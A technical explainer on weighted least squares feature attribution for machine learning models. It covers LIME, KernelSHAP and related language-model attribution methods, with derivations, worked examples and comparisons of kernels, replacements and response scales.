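# Weighted least squares attribution: absolute linear coefficients as feature importance scores

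## How importance scores are computed from masked inputs

Weighted least squares attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a machine learning model's output. The parts can be words in an email, sentences in a prompt to a language model, patches of a photograph or columns of a table. An analyst repeatedly removes a random subset of the parts and runs the model on what remains, then fits a linear equation to the results, with one coefficient per part. A part's importance score is the absolute value of its coefficient divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients.

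Importance scores are meant to show which parts of a particular input drove a particular output. Accuracy on test data doesn't show this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. The words behind one of its predictions were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier was relying on a quirk of the dataset. The researchers found this with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method introduced in the paper that follows most of the procedure below.

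The method only needs to send altered inputs to the model and read the outputs, whereas gradient-based methods need the model's parameters. The same code therefore works on a random forest, an image network or a language model behind a company's paid interface. However, the method has to run the model many times, which can be slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 altered inputs, but around ten minutes for one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier.

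### The procedure in seven steps

1. Split the input into d features. A feature is any part that the analyst keeps or removes as a unit, such as a word, a sentence or an image patch.
2. Draw n masks. A mask z is a string of d zeros and ones, with 1 for a feature that stays and 0 for one that goes, so 101 keeps the first and third of three features. The full mask is all ones and stands for the original input. A common recipe is to flip a fair coin for each feature.
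3. Build the input that matches each mask and run the model on it. Something has to stand in the place of a removed feature (the replacement): a blank, a grey patch, an average value, or nothing at all. Record a single number from the output, for instance the probability of one class. This number is the response, f(z).
4. Give each mask a weight, which sets how much it counts in the fit. The rule that assigns weights is the kernel. Many kernels favour masks that remove little, and a setting called the kernel width decides how fast the weight falls as more features go. Some tools weight every mask equally.
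5. Fit the linear surrogate. This is the equation β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d, with an intercept β₀ and one coefficient, or slope, per feature, that comes closest to the recorded responses.
6. Take the absolute value of every coefficient except the intercept.
7. Divide each absolute value by their sum. The results are the importance shares, and they add up to 100%.

Published tools generally stop after step 5 and show the coefficients with their signs. In LIME's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation shows "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, returns the raw coefficients as attributions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does the same when it traces a language model's answer back to sentences in the documents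 supplied with the question.

Steps 6 and 7 are thus a convention for presenting the fit, and step 6 discards the sign of each coefficient. Studies that rank features by absolute SHAP values also discard the sign (SHAP is a family of attribution scores that includes KernelSHAP, discussed below). *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), on the automated marking of writing, averages absolute SHAP values over a test sample and cautions that the rankings show the size of a contribution but not its direction.

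### Solving for the coefficients

Number the masks from 1 to n. Write $y_k$ for the response to mask k, $w_k$ for its weight and $z_{ki}$ for its i-th digit. Step 5 picks the intercept and slopes that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\Big(y_k-\beta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i z_{ki}\Big)^2 .$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's prediction for one mask. The fit is a weighted linear regression in which the masks are the data points and the model's outputs are the variable to predict.

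To solve it, stack the masks as the rows of a matrix Z and put a column of ones in front for the intercept. Stack the responses in a vector y, and place the weights on the diagonal of a matrix W. Setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero gives d + 1 linear equations, the normal equations Z′WZβ = Z′Wy, where the prime marks a transpose. Their solution is

$$\hat\beta=(Z'WZ)^{-1}Z'Wy .$$

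The entry of Z′Wy for feature i is the weighted sum of the responses over all masks that keep i. The entry of Z′WZ for features i and j is the total weight of the masks that keep both. If the random draw keeps features 1 and 2 together unusually often, feature 1's sum includes some of feature 2's effect, and multiplying by the inverse of Z′WZ removes it.

W must appear twice in the formula. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) defines similar matrices for KernelSHAP but omits the second W from the solution, which gives wrong coefficients when the weights are unequal.

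The inverse in the weighted least squares solution doesn't always exist. With d features, the fit needs at least d + 1 different masks, and each feature must be present in some and absent in others. If every mask keeps a feature, its column is all ones, identical to the intercept's column, so the fit can't separate the feature's coefficient from the intercept.

Many implementations add a penalty to the objective, which also solves this problem. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls all the coefficients towards zero and makes the equations solvable even with few masks. The lasso adds λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

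How much the penalty matters depends on the number of masks. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, report that LIME for images uses ridge with λ = 1 by default. With 1,000 masks and about 100 image patches, they judge this penalty small enough to ignore and analyse the fit as if λ were zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, use only 32 masks for 98 sentences in their main illustration. Plain least squares would need at least 99 masks, but the lasso makes the fit possible on the assumption that only a handful of sentences matter. They checked this assumption on a summarisation task and a question-answering task, and found that even in long documents, few sentences changed the answer's probability by a factor of two or more when removed.

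KernelSHAP adds a constraint instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use a kernel that is infinite at two masks, the full one and the empty one. The surrogate has to match the model exactly at both, so the intercept equals the response to the empty mask, and the coefficients add up to the difference between the two responses. Call that difference Δ. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution as

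$$\hat\beta=A^{-1}\Big(b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1'A^{-1}b-\Delta}{\mathbf 1'A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\Big).$$

β̂ holds only the slopes, and **1** is a column of ones. A is the average of zz′ over the sampled masks, which is Z′WZ without the intercept. The vector b is the average of z times the difference between the response and the empty mask's response. A⁻¹b gives the coefficients the fit would produce without the requirement on their sum. The numerator is the difference between the sum of those coefficients and Δ, and the rest of the formula spreads the correction over the features.

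W is missing here because Covert and Lee draw the masks with probabilities proportional to the kernel. Masks with larger weights are drawn more often, so each draw counts equally in the fit. As the number of draws grows, this leads to the same coefficients as weighting the masks in the fit. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) keeps Z, W and y and treats the problem as constrained weighted least squares. It shows that when the fit uses every possible mask, the solution equals the Shapley values, which KernelSHAP is designed to estimate. Using a sample of masks gives an estimate of these values.

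### What a linear surrogate leaves out

A model's response can depend on its features in complicated ways, but on masks there is a limit to how complicated it can get. With d features there are 2^d masks, so f is a list of 2^d numbers. A polynomial with one term for each set of features also has 2^d numbers to choose, and it can reproduce the list exactly:

$$f(z)=\sum_{T} a(T)\prod_{i\in T} z_i .$$

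The sum runs over every set T of features, including the empty one. It has no squares or higher powers because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The product equals 1 only if the mask keeps everything in T, so a(T) is the amount added to the response only when all the features in T are present. When T contains two or more features, a(T) is an interaction term.

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, give the formula for reading the terms off the responses. Writing f(S) for the response when the mask keeps exactly the features in S, it is

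$$a(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}f(S).$$

In practice, one computes the terms from the smallest set up. The term for the empty set is f(∅), the response with every feature removed. The term for feature 1 is f({1}), the response with only feature 1 present, minus f(∅). The term for the pair {1, 2} is f({1,2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅), which is what the pair adds beyond what its members add separately.

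The expansion is exact for a neural network as well as for a lookup table. When d is large, though, it has too many terms to be useful as an explanation. With 20 features, it has 1,048,576 terms. The linear surrogate has only 21, an intercept and 20 slopes, because it leaves out the terms for pairs and larger sets of features.

### A worked example with three features

A search engine might score a document with the response f(z) = z₁z₂ + 0.4z₃, where features 1 and 2 are a first name and a surname that count only as a pair, and feature 3 is a city name that adds 0.4 by itself. The polynomial's only nonzero coefficients are a({1,2}) = 1 and a({3}) = 0.4. Three features give eight masks, which is few enough to use them all, and every mask gets the same weight.

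| Mask (z₁z₂z₃) | Response f(z) | Surrogate's prediction | Response minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 001 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 010 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 011 | 0.4 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 101 | 0.4 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 111 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 0.25 |

When all masks are present and equally weighted, each coefficient is the mean response with the feature minus the mean response without it, so no matrix inversion is needed. The four masks that keep feature 1 have responses 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.7. The four that remove it have responses 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.2, so the coefficient is 0.5. Feature 2 has the same role in the formula, so its coefficient is also 0.5. For feature 3, the means are 0.65 and 0.25, which gives a coefficient of 0.4.

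The shortcut works because the masks are balanced. Feature 2 is kept in half of the masks that keep feature 1 and in half of those that remove it. The same is true of feature 3, so the slopes of the other features cancel in the comparison. Garreau and Mardaoui derive an equivalent formula for LIME in the limit of a very large kernel width, where all masks have the same weight. Their formula is twice the difference between the mean response with the feature and the overall mean.

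The intercept follows from the averages. All eight responses average 0.45, and each feature is present half the time, so the intercept is 0.45 − ½(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4) = −0.25. The normal equations agree:

$$\begin{aligned}
8\beta_0+4\beta_1+4\beta_2+4\beta_3&=3.6\\
4\beta_0+4\beta_1+2\beta_2+2\beta_3&=2.8\\
4\beta_0+2\beta_1+4\beta_2+2\beta_3&=2.8\\
4\beta_0+2\beta_1+2\beta_2+4\beta_3&=2.6
\end{aligned}$$

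The numbers on the left are counts of masks (eight in all, four that keep any given feature, and two that keep any given pair), and those on the right are sums of responses.

For the importance shares, the absolute coefficients sum to 1.4, and dividing gives 36%, 36% and 29%. (They add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The surrogate's prediction is off by 0.25 on every mask. At the full mask, which is the input the analyst wanted to explain, it predicts 1.15 where the true response is 1.4. When every feature is removed, it predicts a negative score, which this response never produces. Even so, no other choice of intercept and slopes has a smaller total squared error over the eight masks. The errors come from the product z₁z₂. Feature 1 adds 1 to the response when feature 2 is present and nothing when it is absent, but the surrogate has only one slope for feature 1, so the fit sets that slope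 to the average, 0.5.

Least squares moves the polynomial's interaction term into the remaining coefficients. By Marichal and Mathonet's formula for equal weights, an interaction between two features adds half its size to each of their slopes and subtracts a quarter of its size from the intercept, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25. Deleting the term instead would leave slopes of 0, 0 and 0.4, and the two names would look irrelevant. The product of two features is a standard small test case for attribution methods. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply two other methods to it with a zero replacement, and both also split the credit evenly.

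A linear equation sometimes fits real inputs well. The 98-sentence example in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' paper concerns an answer about the weather in Antarctica by Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. The answer depended mostly on two of the sentences. The model's responses fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two the mask kept, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Because there was so little interaction for a linear equation to miss, its predictions closely matched the model's responses.

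### From game theory to language model prompts

The fit comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which a game assigns a number to every subset of players, just as f assigns a number to every set of kept features. Marichal and Mathonet trace two early versions. Charnes and colleagues (1988) used weighted least squares to approximate a game by a sum of individual amounts, which had to add up to the total. One choice of weights gave them the Shapley value, a player's average effect over all orders of joining. Hammer and Holzman (1992) used neither the weights nor the requirement, and obtained the Banzhaf value, a player's average effect over all subsets of the others. The worked example above is their problem with three players. LIME brought the regression to machine learning in 2016 with a kernel chosen by judgement. KernelSHAP followed in 2017 with the kernel that yields Shapley values,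 and Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they found the earlier econometrics formulation while preparing their manuscript. In 2024, ContextCite applied the fit to language model prompts by removing sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applied it to single tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, ran LIME on the sentences of a prompt as a baseline for their own method.

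Rezaee and colleagues used the same regression for all models but needed two versions of step 3. For models with open weights, they recorded the log-probability of the original output sentence after each removal. GPT-4o-Mini's interface did not provide these probabilities, so they had the model write a new answer for each mask and scored how well it preserved the content of the original sentence.

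The implementations differ mostly in their settings:

| Implementation | Draw of masks | Weights in the fit | Penalty | Number of masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for images (Garreau and Mardaoui) | fair coin per feature | exponential kernel, width 0.25 | ridge, λ = 1 | 1,000 by default |
| LIME in Captum | fair coin per feature | exponential kernel, width 1.0 | lasso, λ = 0.01 | 25 by default |
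| KernelSHAP (Covert and Lee) | in proportion to the Shapley kernel | equal | optional | up to the user |
| ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | fair coin per feature | equal | lasso | 32 in the Antarctica example |
| LIME on prompts (Rezaee and colleagues) | random | exponential kernel, width 0.25 | lasso, λ from cross-validation | at most 1,000 |

Kernels with the same nominal width can give the same mask different weights. The image kernel divides the squared distance by twice the squared width, while the prompt kernel leaves out the factor of two. At a nominal width of 0.25, a mask that removes half the features gets a weight of about 0.50 from the image kernel and 0.25 from the prompt kernel.

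## Choosing the features, the replacement and the measured output

The analyst makes three choices before fitting the regression: what counts as a feature, what replaces a removed feature, and which number to record from the output. Each choice can change the importance shares, even when the model and the input stay the same.

### Words, sentences, patches and columns

In a table, each column is an obvious feature, but for text and images the features have to be chosen. LIME's image version groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches, and its text version treats each distinct word as one feature, so a word that occurs five times gets a single score.

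The placement of patch boundaries affects the scores. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME returns for a simple shape detector, a function that equals 1 if every pixel of a given shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. When the shape lies inside one patch and the replacement is black, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. When the shape crosses into a second patch, both get about 1/2, even if the second contains only a few of the shape's pixels. When the shape spans p patches and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1). Four patches would get about 1/8 each, for a total of about 1/2. The importance shares don't show this shrinkage, because each of the four patches still gets 25%.

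The detector behaves like the first name and surname in the search engine example, which counted only as a pair. If the analyst merges the two names into one feature, the response becomes the merged feature plus 0.4 times the city name, which a linear surrogate fits exactly. The full name still gets 71% and the city 29%, but the prediction errors are gone. Coarser features thus absorb any interaction between the parts they contain. They also need fewer masks. With plain least squares, a page of 500 words in 25 sentences takes at least 501 masks if the features are words and 26 if they are sentences.

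Scoring a whole sentence as one feature can hide the effects of individual words. In the review sentence "The food was superb but the waiter was rude", "superb" may raise a sentiment score by as much as "rude" lowers it. The sentence would then get a coefficient near zero, even though both words had large effects.

### What stands in for a removed feature

Removing a feature is easy in text, where one can simply delete a word, but most other models need a value in every position. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes three common ways to handle a removed feature: inserting a fixed baseline value, averaging the model's output over values drawn from the data as a whole, or averaging it over values drawn from cases that match the remaining features.

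A coefficient measures the effect of swapping the feature for its replacement, so it depends on how far apart the two are. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for a linear image model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number and adds up the results. In the limit of many masks and with no penalty, patch j gets the coefficient

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u).$$

The sum runs over the pixels u in the patch J_j. Here λ_u is the model's own weight for the pixel, ξ_u is the pixel's value in the original image, and the barred ξ_u is its value in the replacement. The kernel width does not appear in the sum, so it does not affect the coefficients for a linear model.

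The same formula works for a table with one column per feature. Suppose a model adds 3,000 to a house's price for every square metre of floor area, and a house has 100 square metres. Floor area gets a coefficient of 6,000 if the replacement is the average area of 98 square metres, and 300,000 if the replacement is zero. The model uses floor area the same way in both cases, but the first coefficient is much smaller because the house is close to average size, so the replacement hardly changes the input.

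LIME's default replacement for an image patch, the patch's mean colour, is prone to this problem. If the model gives every pixel in a patch the same weight, the differences from the mean cancel and the coefficient is exactly zero. Patches are also fairly uniform by construction, so painting one in its mean colour may leave it looking much the same. The shape detector can fail similarly. If the whole shape lies in patches whose mean brightness is above the threshold, no mask switches the detector off, and every coefficient is zero.

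Drawing replacement values from matching cases changes the scores for a different reason. Suppose a model returns column 1 and ignores column 2, but the two columns are always equal in the data. Both are 1 in the input being explained, and their average is 0. With the average as a fixed replacement, column 1 gets a coefficient of 1 and column 2 gets 0. With matching cases, removing column 1 has no effect as long as column 2 is present, because every matching case has a 1 in column 1. The response is 0 when both columns are missing and 1 otherwise, so an equal-weight fit gives each column 0.5. Column 2 now gets a score because it carries information about the output, even though the model reads only column 1, as the fixed-replacement scores show.

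In text, the gap can also be filled with other tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with the end-of-sequence token. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the Crest framework, which masks parts of a sentence and edits the masked tokens to produce a new version. New wording can keep the text fluent, but the result then depends on which words are used.

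### Why random masks produce strange inputs

If a fair coin flip decides whether to keep each word of a 100-word prompt, usually 40 to 60 words remain, scattered at random. People rarely write prompts like this, and the model's training data probably contained few such texts. Lin and colleagues show that two models can agree on all realistic inputs but respond differently to masked ones, and so get different scores. Drawing replacements from matching cases keeps the inputs realistic, but estimating the distribution of those replacements is difficult and error-prone.

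Choosing masks at random lets the regression separate features that go together in real data. If the analyst instead regressed the model's outputs on the features of real inputs, and two of those features always rose and fell together, many combinations of coefficients would fit equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't separate them. When masks are drawn with independent fair coins, on average a quarter keep both features, a quarter keep neither, and half keep exactly one. The correlation between the two mask digits is therefore zero on average, however closely the features go together in real data. Weighting the masks with a kernel can bring some correlation back, but when the weights depend only on how many features a mask removes, that correlation is the same for every pair, and the regression takes it into account.

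This is the difference between an experiment and an observational study, but it makes some inputs unrealistic. If two features always occur together, a mask that replaces one and keeps the other produces an input that is never found in real data.

### The objection for language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that removing text is an unreliable way to study language models. They are criticizing tests of the explanations that language models write for their own answers, but they count LIME among the perturbation methods, and their reasons also apply to importance scores. When the relevant text is missing, a language model may fall back on what it learned in training. For example, it may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been deleted. Unnatural text can also trigger a refusal, and an edit as small as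 removing a comma can change the output.

Stored knowledge is a smaller problem for importance scores than it may seem. If the model gives the same answer with or without a passage, the answer didn't depend on the passage in that context, and a score near zero is correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept a version of this, noting that if an explanation marks certain words as important and the prediction stays the same without them, this can count as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

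Refusals are harder to deal with. Deleting a few words from a harmless medical question may make it look like a request for something dangerous, and the model may refuse to answer. The output then changes completely, so the deleted words get high scores that reflect how the model handles a damaged prompt, even though those words may have contributed little to the original answer.

*Compared to What?* (2026) suggests a control for this kind of problem. Besides the targeted edit, the experimenter makes "benign" edits that shouldn't affect the output. If the benign edits change the output about as much, the experimenter can't attribute the change to the content of the targeted edit. An analyst computing importance scores could similarly add a filler sentence to the prompt as an extra feature. If another sentence scores no higher than the filler, its score is weak evidence that it matters.

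Perturbation also works on closed models, and the literature review in *TRUE* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used model-agnostic approaches. Researchers also use it to check other kinds of attribution. For example, the test in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* removes sentences in order of their scores and records how fast the probability of the original output falls. The objection seems to be a reason to change how perturbation is done more than a reason to give it up. Removing whole sentences usually leaves grammatical text, so it avoids much of the strangeness that comes from deleting single words.

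### Probability, log-probability or log-odds

For a classifier, the simplest response is the probability p of one class. One can also record its logarithm, or the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Whether the features interact can depend on which of the three is used, even though each determines the other two.

Take a model with two features whose log-odds are −4 + 3z₁ + 3z₂:

| Mask (z₁z₂) | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
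|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| 01 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.13 |
| Interaction term | 0 | 0.36 | −1.52 |

The last row uses the previous section's formula for a pair, which gives 0.881 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.018 = 0.36 for the probabilities. A linear surrogate with both slopes equal to 3 reproduces the log-odds exactly. A linear surrogate fitted to the probabilities with equal weights has both slopes equal to 0.43 and an error of 0.09 on every response.

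Each feature adds 3 to the log-odds, but the first one added raises the probability by 0.25 and the second raises it by 0.61. On the probability scale, the two features therefore seem to reinforce each other. On the log-probability scale they seem partly redundant, since the first adds 2.70 and the second only 1.19. A claim that two features interact is therefore incomplete without the scale. Log-odds are the best scale for this example because the features' effects add up on it, but the probability scale would be better for a model that adds up probabilities.

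Log-odds also make changes easier to detect when the model is very confident. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 is about 0.01 in probability and in log-probability, but 4.6 in log-odds. ContextCite uses log-odds.

For long generated texts, log-odds and log-probability are nearly the same. The probability p of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so 50 tokens at 0.8 each give a p of about 0.00001. The log-odds are log p − log(1 − p), and when p is that small, log(1 − p) is almost zero.

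### Distance from the original output: gSMILE

Some interfaces return only text. In that case, one can compare each new output with the original output and record how different they are. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, do this with a distance between texts:

1. Split the prompt into tokens, in practice mostly words, and create variants that keep, drop or substitute some of them.
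2. Run the language model on the original prompt and on every variant.
3. Measure the distance between each variant and the original prompt. The measure is Word Mover's Distance, which represents words as points in a space of meanings and finds the cheapest way to move one text's words onto the other's.
4. Turn this input distance δ into a weight, exp(−(δ/σ)²), where σ is the kernel width.
5. Measure the distance between each new output and the original output in a similar way. This is the response.
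6. Estimate by resampling whether chance alone could explain each output distance, and discard the variants for which it plausibly could.
7. Fit a weighted linear regression of the output distances on the digits that record which tokens each variant kept.

The two distances serve different purposes, and descriptions of the method sometimes confuse them. Dehghani's (2025) thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, first describes the weights as based on distances between outputs, but its equations compute them from distances between prompts, as in step 4. The equations make more sense, because weights based on distances between outputs would give the least influence to the variants that changed the output most.

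Step 6 is questionable because a strict filter can make it impossible to score an important word. Suppose only one word in the prompt matters. Variants that keep this word produce nearly the original output, so the filter discards them. All the remaining variants lack the word, so the fit can't estimate its coefficient.

The paper treats the fitted coefficients as the relative importance of each token and displays them as a heatmap, with darker red for more important tokens. It gives no formula for the colours and doesn't mention taking absolute values or dividing by a total. Absolute values matter because coefficients fitted to a distance tend to be negative. The distance is zero for the full prompt and cannot be negative for any other. Keeping an important word holds the output close to the original, so the word's coefficient is negative. If removing word 1 moves the output by 0.6, removing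 word 2 moves it by 0.1, and removing both moves it by 0.7, the distance is 0.7 − 0.6z₁ − 0.1z₂. Colouring the words by their signed coefficients, from low to high, would make the less important word look more important.

Distances also lose the direction of a change, which can create interactions. Suppose a model's score is z₁ − z₂, so feature 1 raises it and feature 2 lowers it by the same amount. A regression on the score gives coefficients of 1 and −1, and importance shares of 50% each. If the measured output is instead the distance from the original score, it is 0 with both features, 1 with either one alone, and 0 with neither, because the effects of removing the two features cancel. With equal weights on these four cases, both coefficients are zero and the shares are undefined.

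The choice of distance also affects how well the surrogate fits. In a test on GPT-3.5 with 30 variants, Dehghani and colleagues tried several combinations of distances for the prompts and the outputs. The weighted R-squared (the fraction of the weighted variance in the responses that the linear surrogate accounts for) ranged from 0.32 with cosine distance for both to 0.71 with Word Mover's Distance for both. They also list two problems relevant to the objection above: deleting a single token can change the output far more than it changes the meaning, and models sometimes invent content when a prompt is degraded.

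### Scoring a fixed answer: RoPE-LIME

gSMILE has to generate a new answer for every variant, which is expensive and adds noise, since generation is partly random. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, avoid this by asking the closed model for one answer and keeping it fixed. A smaller open model then reads each masked prompt and computes how likely the fixed answer is. They describe the response as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the result for the full prompt. This quantity normally measures how far apart two probability distributions are, although their formula applies it to two likelihood scores, which are single numbers. It is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise, so the coefficients should again tend to be negative. Unlike gSMILE's paper, theirs then converts the coefficients into importance shares.

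Picov and Goru also measure the distance between prompts differently. They use a relaxed version of Word Mover's Distance, which takes less computation, on embeddings that reflect context and position. The measure is named after rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position as a rotation of its vector. Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word, and a measure based on relative positions is less sensitive to such shifts. They set the kernel width to the median distance, so a mask at that distance gets a weight of 0.37.

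For longer prompts, they replace gSMILE's variants with a scheme called Sparse-K. The setting k controls how many features are active in each mask, and they try √M, 2√M and 4√M for M features. The number of masks is c · log K, which they describe as growing logarithmically with the number of features. However, in most of their best settings c is M or M/2, so the number of masks grows slightly faster than M. With 16 or fewer features, 4√M is at least M, so that setting can hardly make the masks sparse.

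To compare gSMILE with RoPE-LIME, Picov and Goru took 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and labelled the five most influential words in each by hand. Both methods used 60 masks per question. Picov and Goru measured AUROC, the chance that a labelled word scores higher than an unlabelled one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. gSMILE scored 0.43 and RoPE-LIME scored 0.56. Dehghani and colleagues had reported 0.84 to 0.88 for gSMILE on ten prompts of their own, with different models and labels, so such results depend heavily on the test set.

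When the features were sentences, Sparse-K reached 0.62 on HotpotQA questions with 9 to 11 sentences, and masks that remove one sentence at a time reached 0.50. The comparison somewhat favours Sparse-K, because Picov and Goru chose its best setting on the same questions they used to report its score.

The improvement over gSMILE is hard to interpret because the response, the distance and the model that reads the masked prompts all changed at once. The labels record which words a person considers influential, but the model may rely on other words. Above all, RoPE-LIME's scores describe how the small model, Qwen-8B in these tests, connects the prompt to the answer, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer and may have relied on different parts of the prompt.

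## How the weights determine what a coefficient means

In the search engine example, the response was z₁z₂ + 0.4z₃, and the fit gave the first name and the surname a coefficient of 0.5 each. Each name adds 1 if the other is present and 0 otherwise, and the coefficients were 0.5 because all eight masks had the same weight. If masks that keep the surname had been given more weight, the first name's coefficient would have been closer to 1.

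Exact formulas give the slope for the most common weightings. They assume an unpenalized fit to every possible mask; a fit to a random sample of masks estimates the same slopes with some error. With many samples, a mask's influence depends only on the product of its sampling probability and its kernel weight, so that product is the weight to use in the formulas.

### Equal weights: the Banzhaf value

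As Hammer and Holzman found, equal weights make each slope a Banzhaf value. Marichal and Mathonet write it in two ways:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{a(T)}{2^{|T|-1}} .$$

The first form takes every subset S of the other features, adds feature i, and averages the changes in the response. In the search engine example, the features other than the first name are the surname and the city, which have four subsets. Adding the first name to each subset changes the response by 0, 1, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5.

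The second form uses the interaction terms. Adding feature i to a subset adds a(T) to the response only if the subset already contains the other members of T, which is true of one subset in 2^(|T|−1). For a pair, that is half the subsets, so each name received half of the interaction term.

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting. If the response is 1 when a coalition wins and 0 when it loses, a voter's Banzhaf value is the fraction of coalitions of the other voters that lose but would win if that voter joined. ContextCite includes each source by a fair coin flip and weights all samples equally, so it estimates Banzhaf values, apart from the effect of its lasso penalty.

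### Keeping each feature with probability p

Suppose the analyst instead keeps each feature independently with probability p. A mask that keeps s of the d features then has probability p^s(1 − p)^(d−s). Drawing masks with fair coins and weighting them by this expression gives the same coefficients. At p = 0.8, each additional feature removed divides a mask's weight by four.

The coefficients follow from a result in a later paper. Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, show that when the digits of the mask are independent, feature i gets the same coefficient whether the regression includes all the features or only feature i. A regression on a single yes-or-no variable just compares two averages, so

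$$\beta_i=E[f\mid z_i=1]-E[f\mid z_i=0].$$

Here E[f | z_i = 1] is the average response over masks that keep feature i, and the other average is over masks that remove it. Now replace f by its polynomial and take the terms one at a time:

1. If T does not contain i, its product has the same average in both groups, because the coin for feature i has no bearing on the other coins. The term cancels.
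2. If T contains i, its product is 0 whenever i is absent. When i is present, the product is 1 if the other |T| − 1 members are present too, which happens with probability p^(|T|−1).

Adding up the terms gives the p-formula:

$$\beta_i=\sum_{T\ni i}a(T)\,p^{|T|-1}.$$

Setting p = 0.5 gives the Banzhaf value. In the search engine example, the interaction term between the two names is 1, so each name has a coefficient of p. The city has no interactions, so its coefficient is 0.4 for every p.

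| p | First name | Surname | City | Importance shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25%, 25%, 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 36%, 36%, 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| close to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 42%, 42%, 17% |

The city's share falls from 29% to 20% to 17% as p rises from 0.5 towards 1, although its coefficient stays the same. The ranking can also change, because the city is the most important feature when p is below 0.4.

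The coefficients at the two ends of the table do not involve an average. As p approaches 1, every power of p approaches 1, so the coefficient of each feature in T includes all of a(T). The coefficient of feature i is then the sum of all the terms that contain i, which equals the response to the full input minus the response without feature i. This is the leave-one-out effect. As p approaches 0, only the feature's own term remains, and the coefficient is the response with feature i alone minus the response with no features. In either limit, all d effects can be computed directly from d + 1 runs of the model, without a regression.

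In the first of their two papers, Marichal and Mathonet interpret the formula geometrically. The polynomial for f is also defined for fractional inputs such as z₁ = 0.8. The linear surrogate is the polynomial's tangent plane at the point where every coordinate equals p, so it should be accurate near that point and may be poor far away. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the search engine example, the prediction for the full input improves from 1.15 to 1.36 (the response is 1.4), but the prediction for the empty input worsens from −0.25 to −0.64 (the response is 0).

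The coin can also have a different bias for each feature. The power of p then becomes the product of the probabilities of the *other* members of T. Suppose two features add 1 to the response when both are kept and nothing otherwise, and the draw keeps feature 1 with probability 0.9 and feature 2 with probability 0.5. Feature 1 gets a coefficient of 0.5 and feature 2 gets 0.9, even though they play the same role in the response. Marichal and Mathonet prove that, for independent draws, features with the same role are guaranteed the same coefficient only if all the probabilities are equal.

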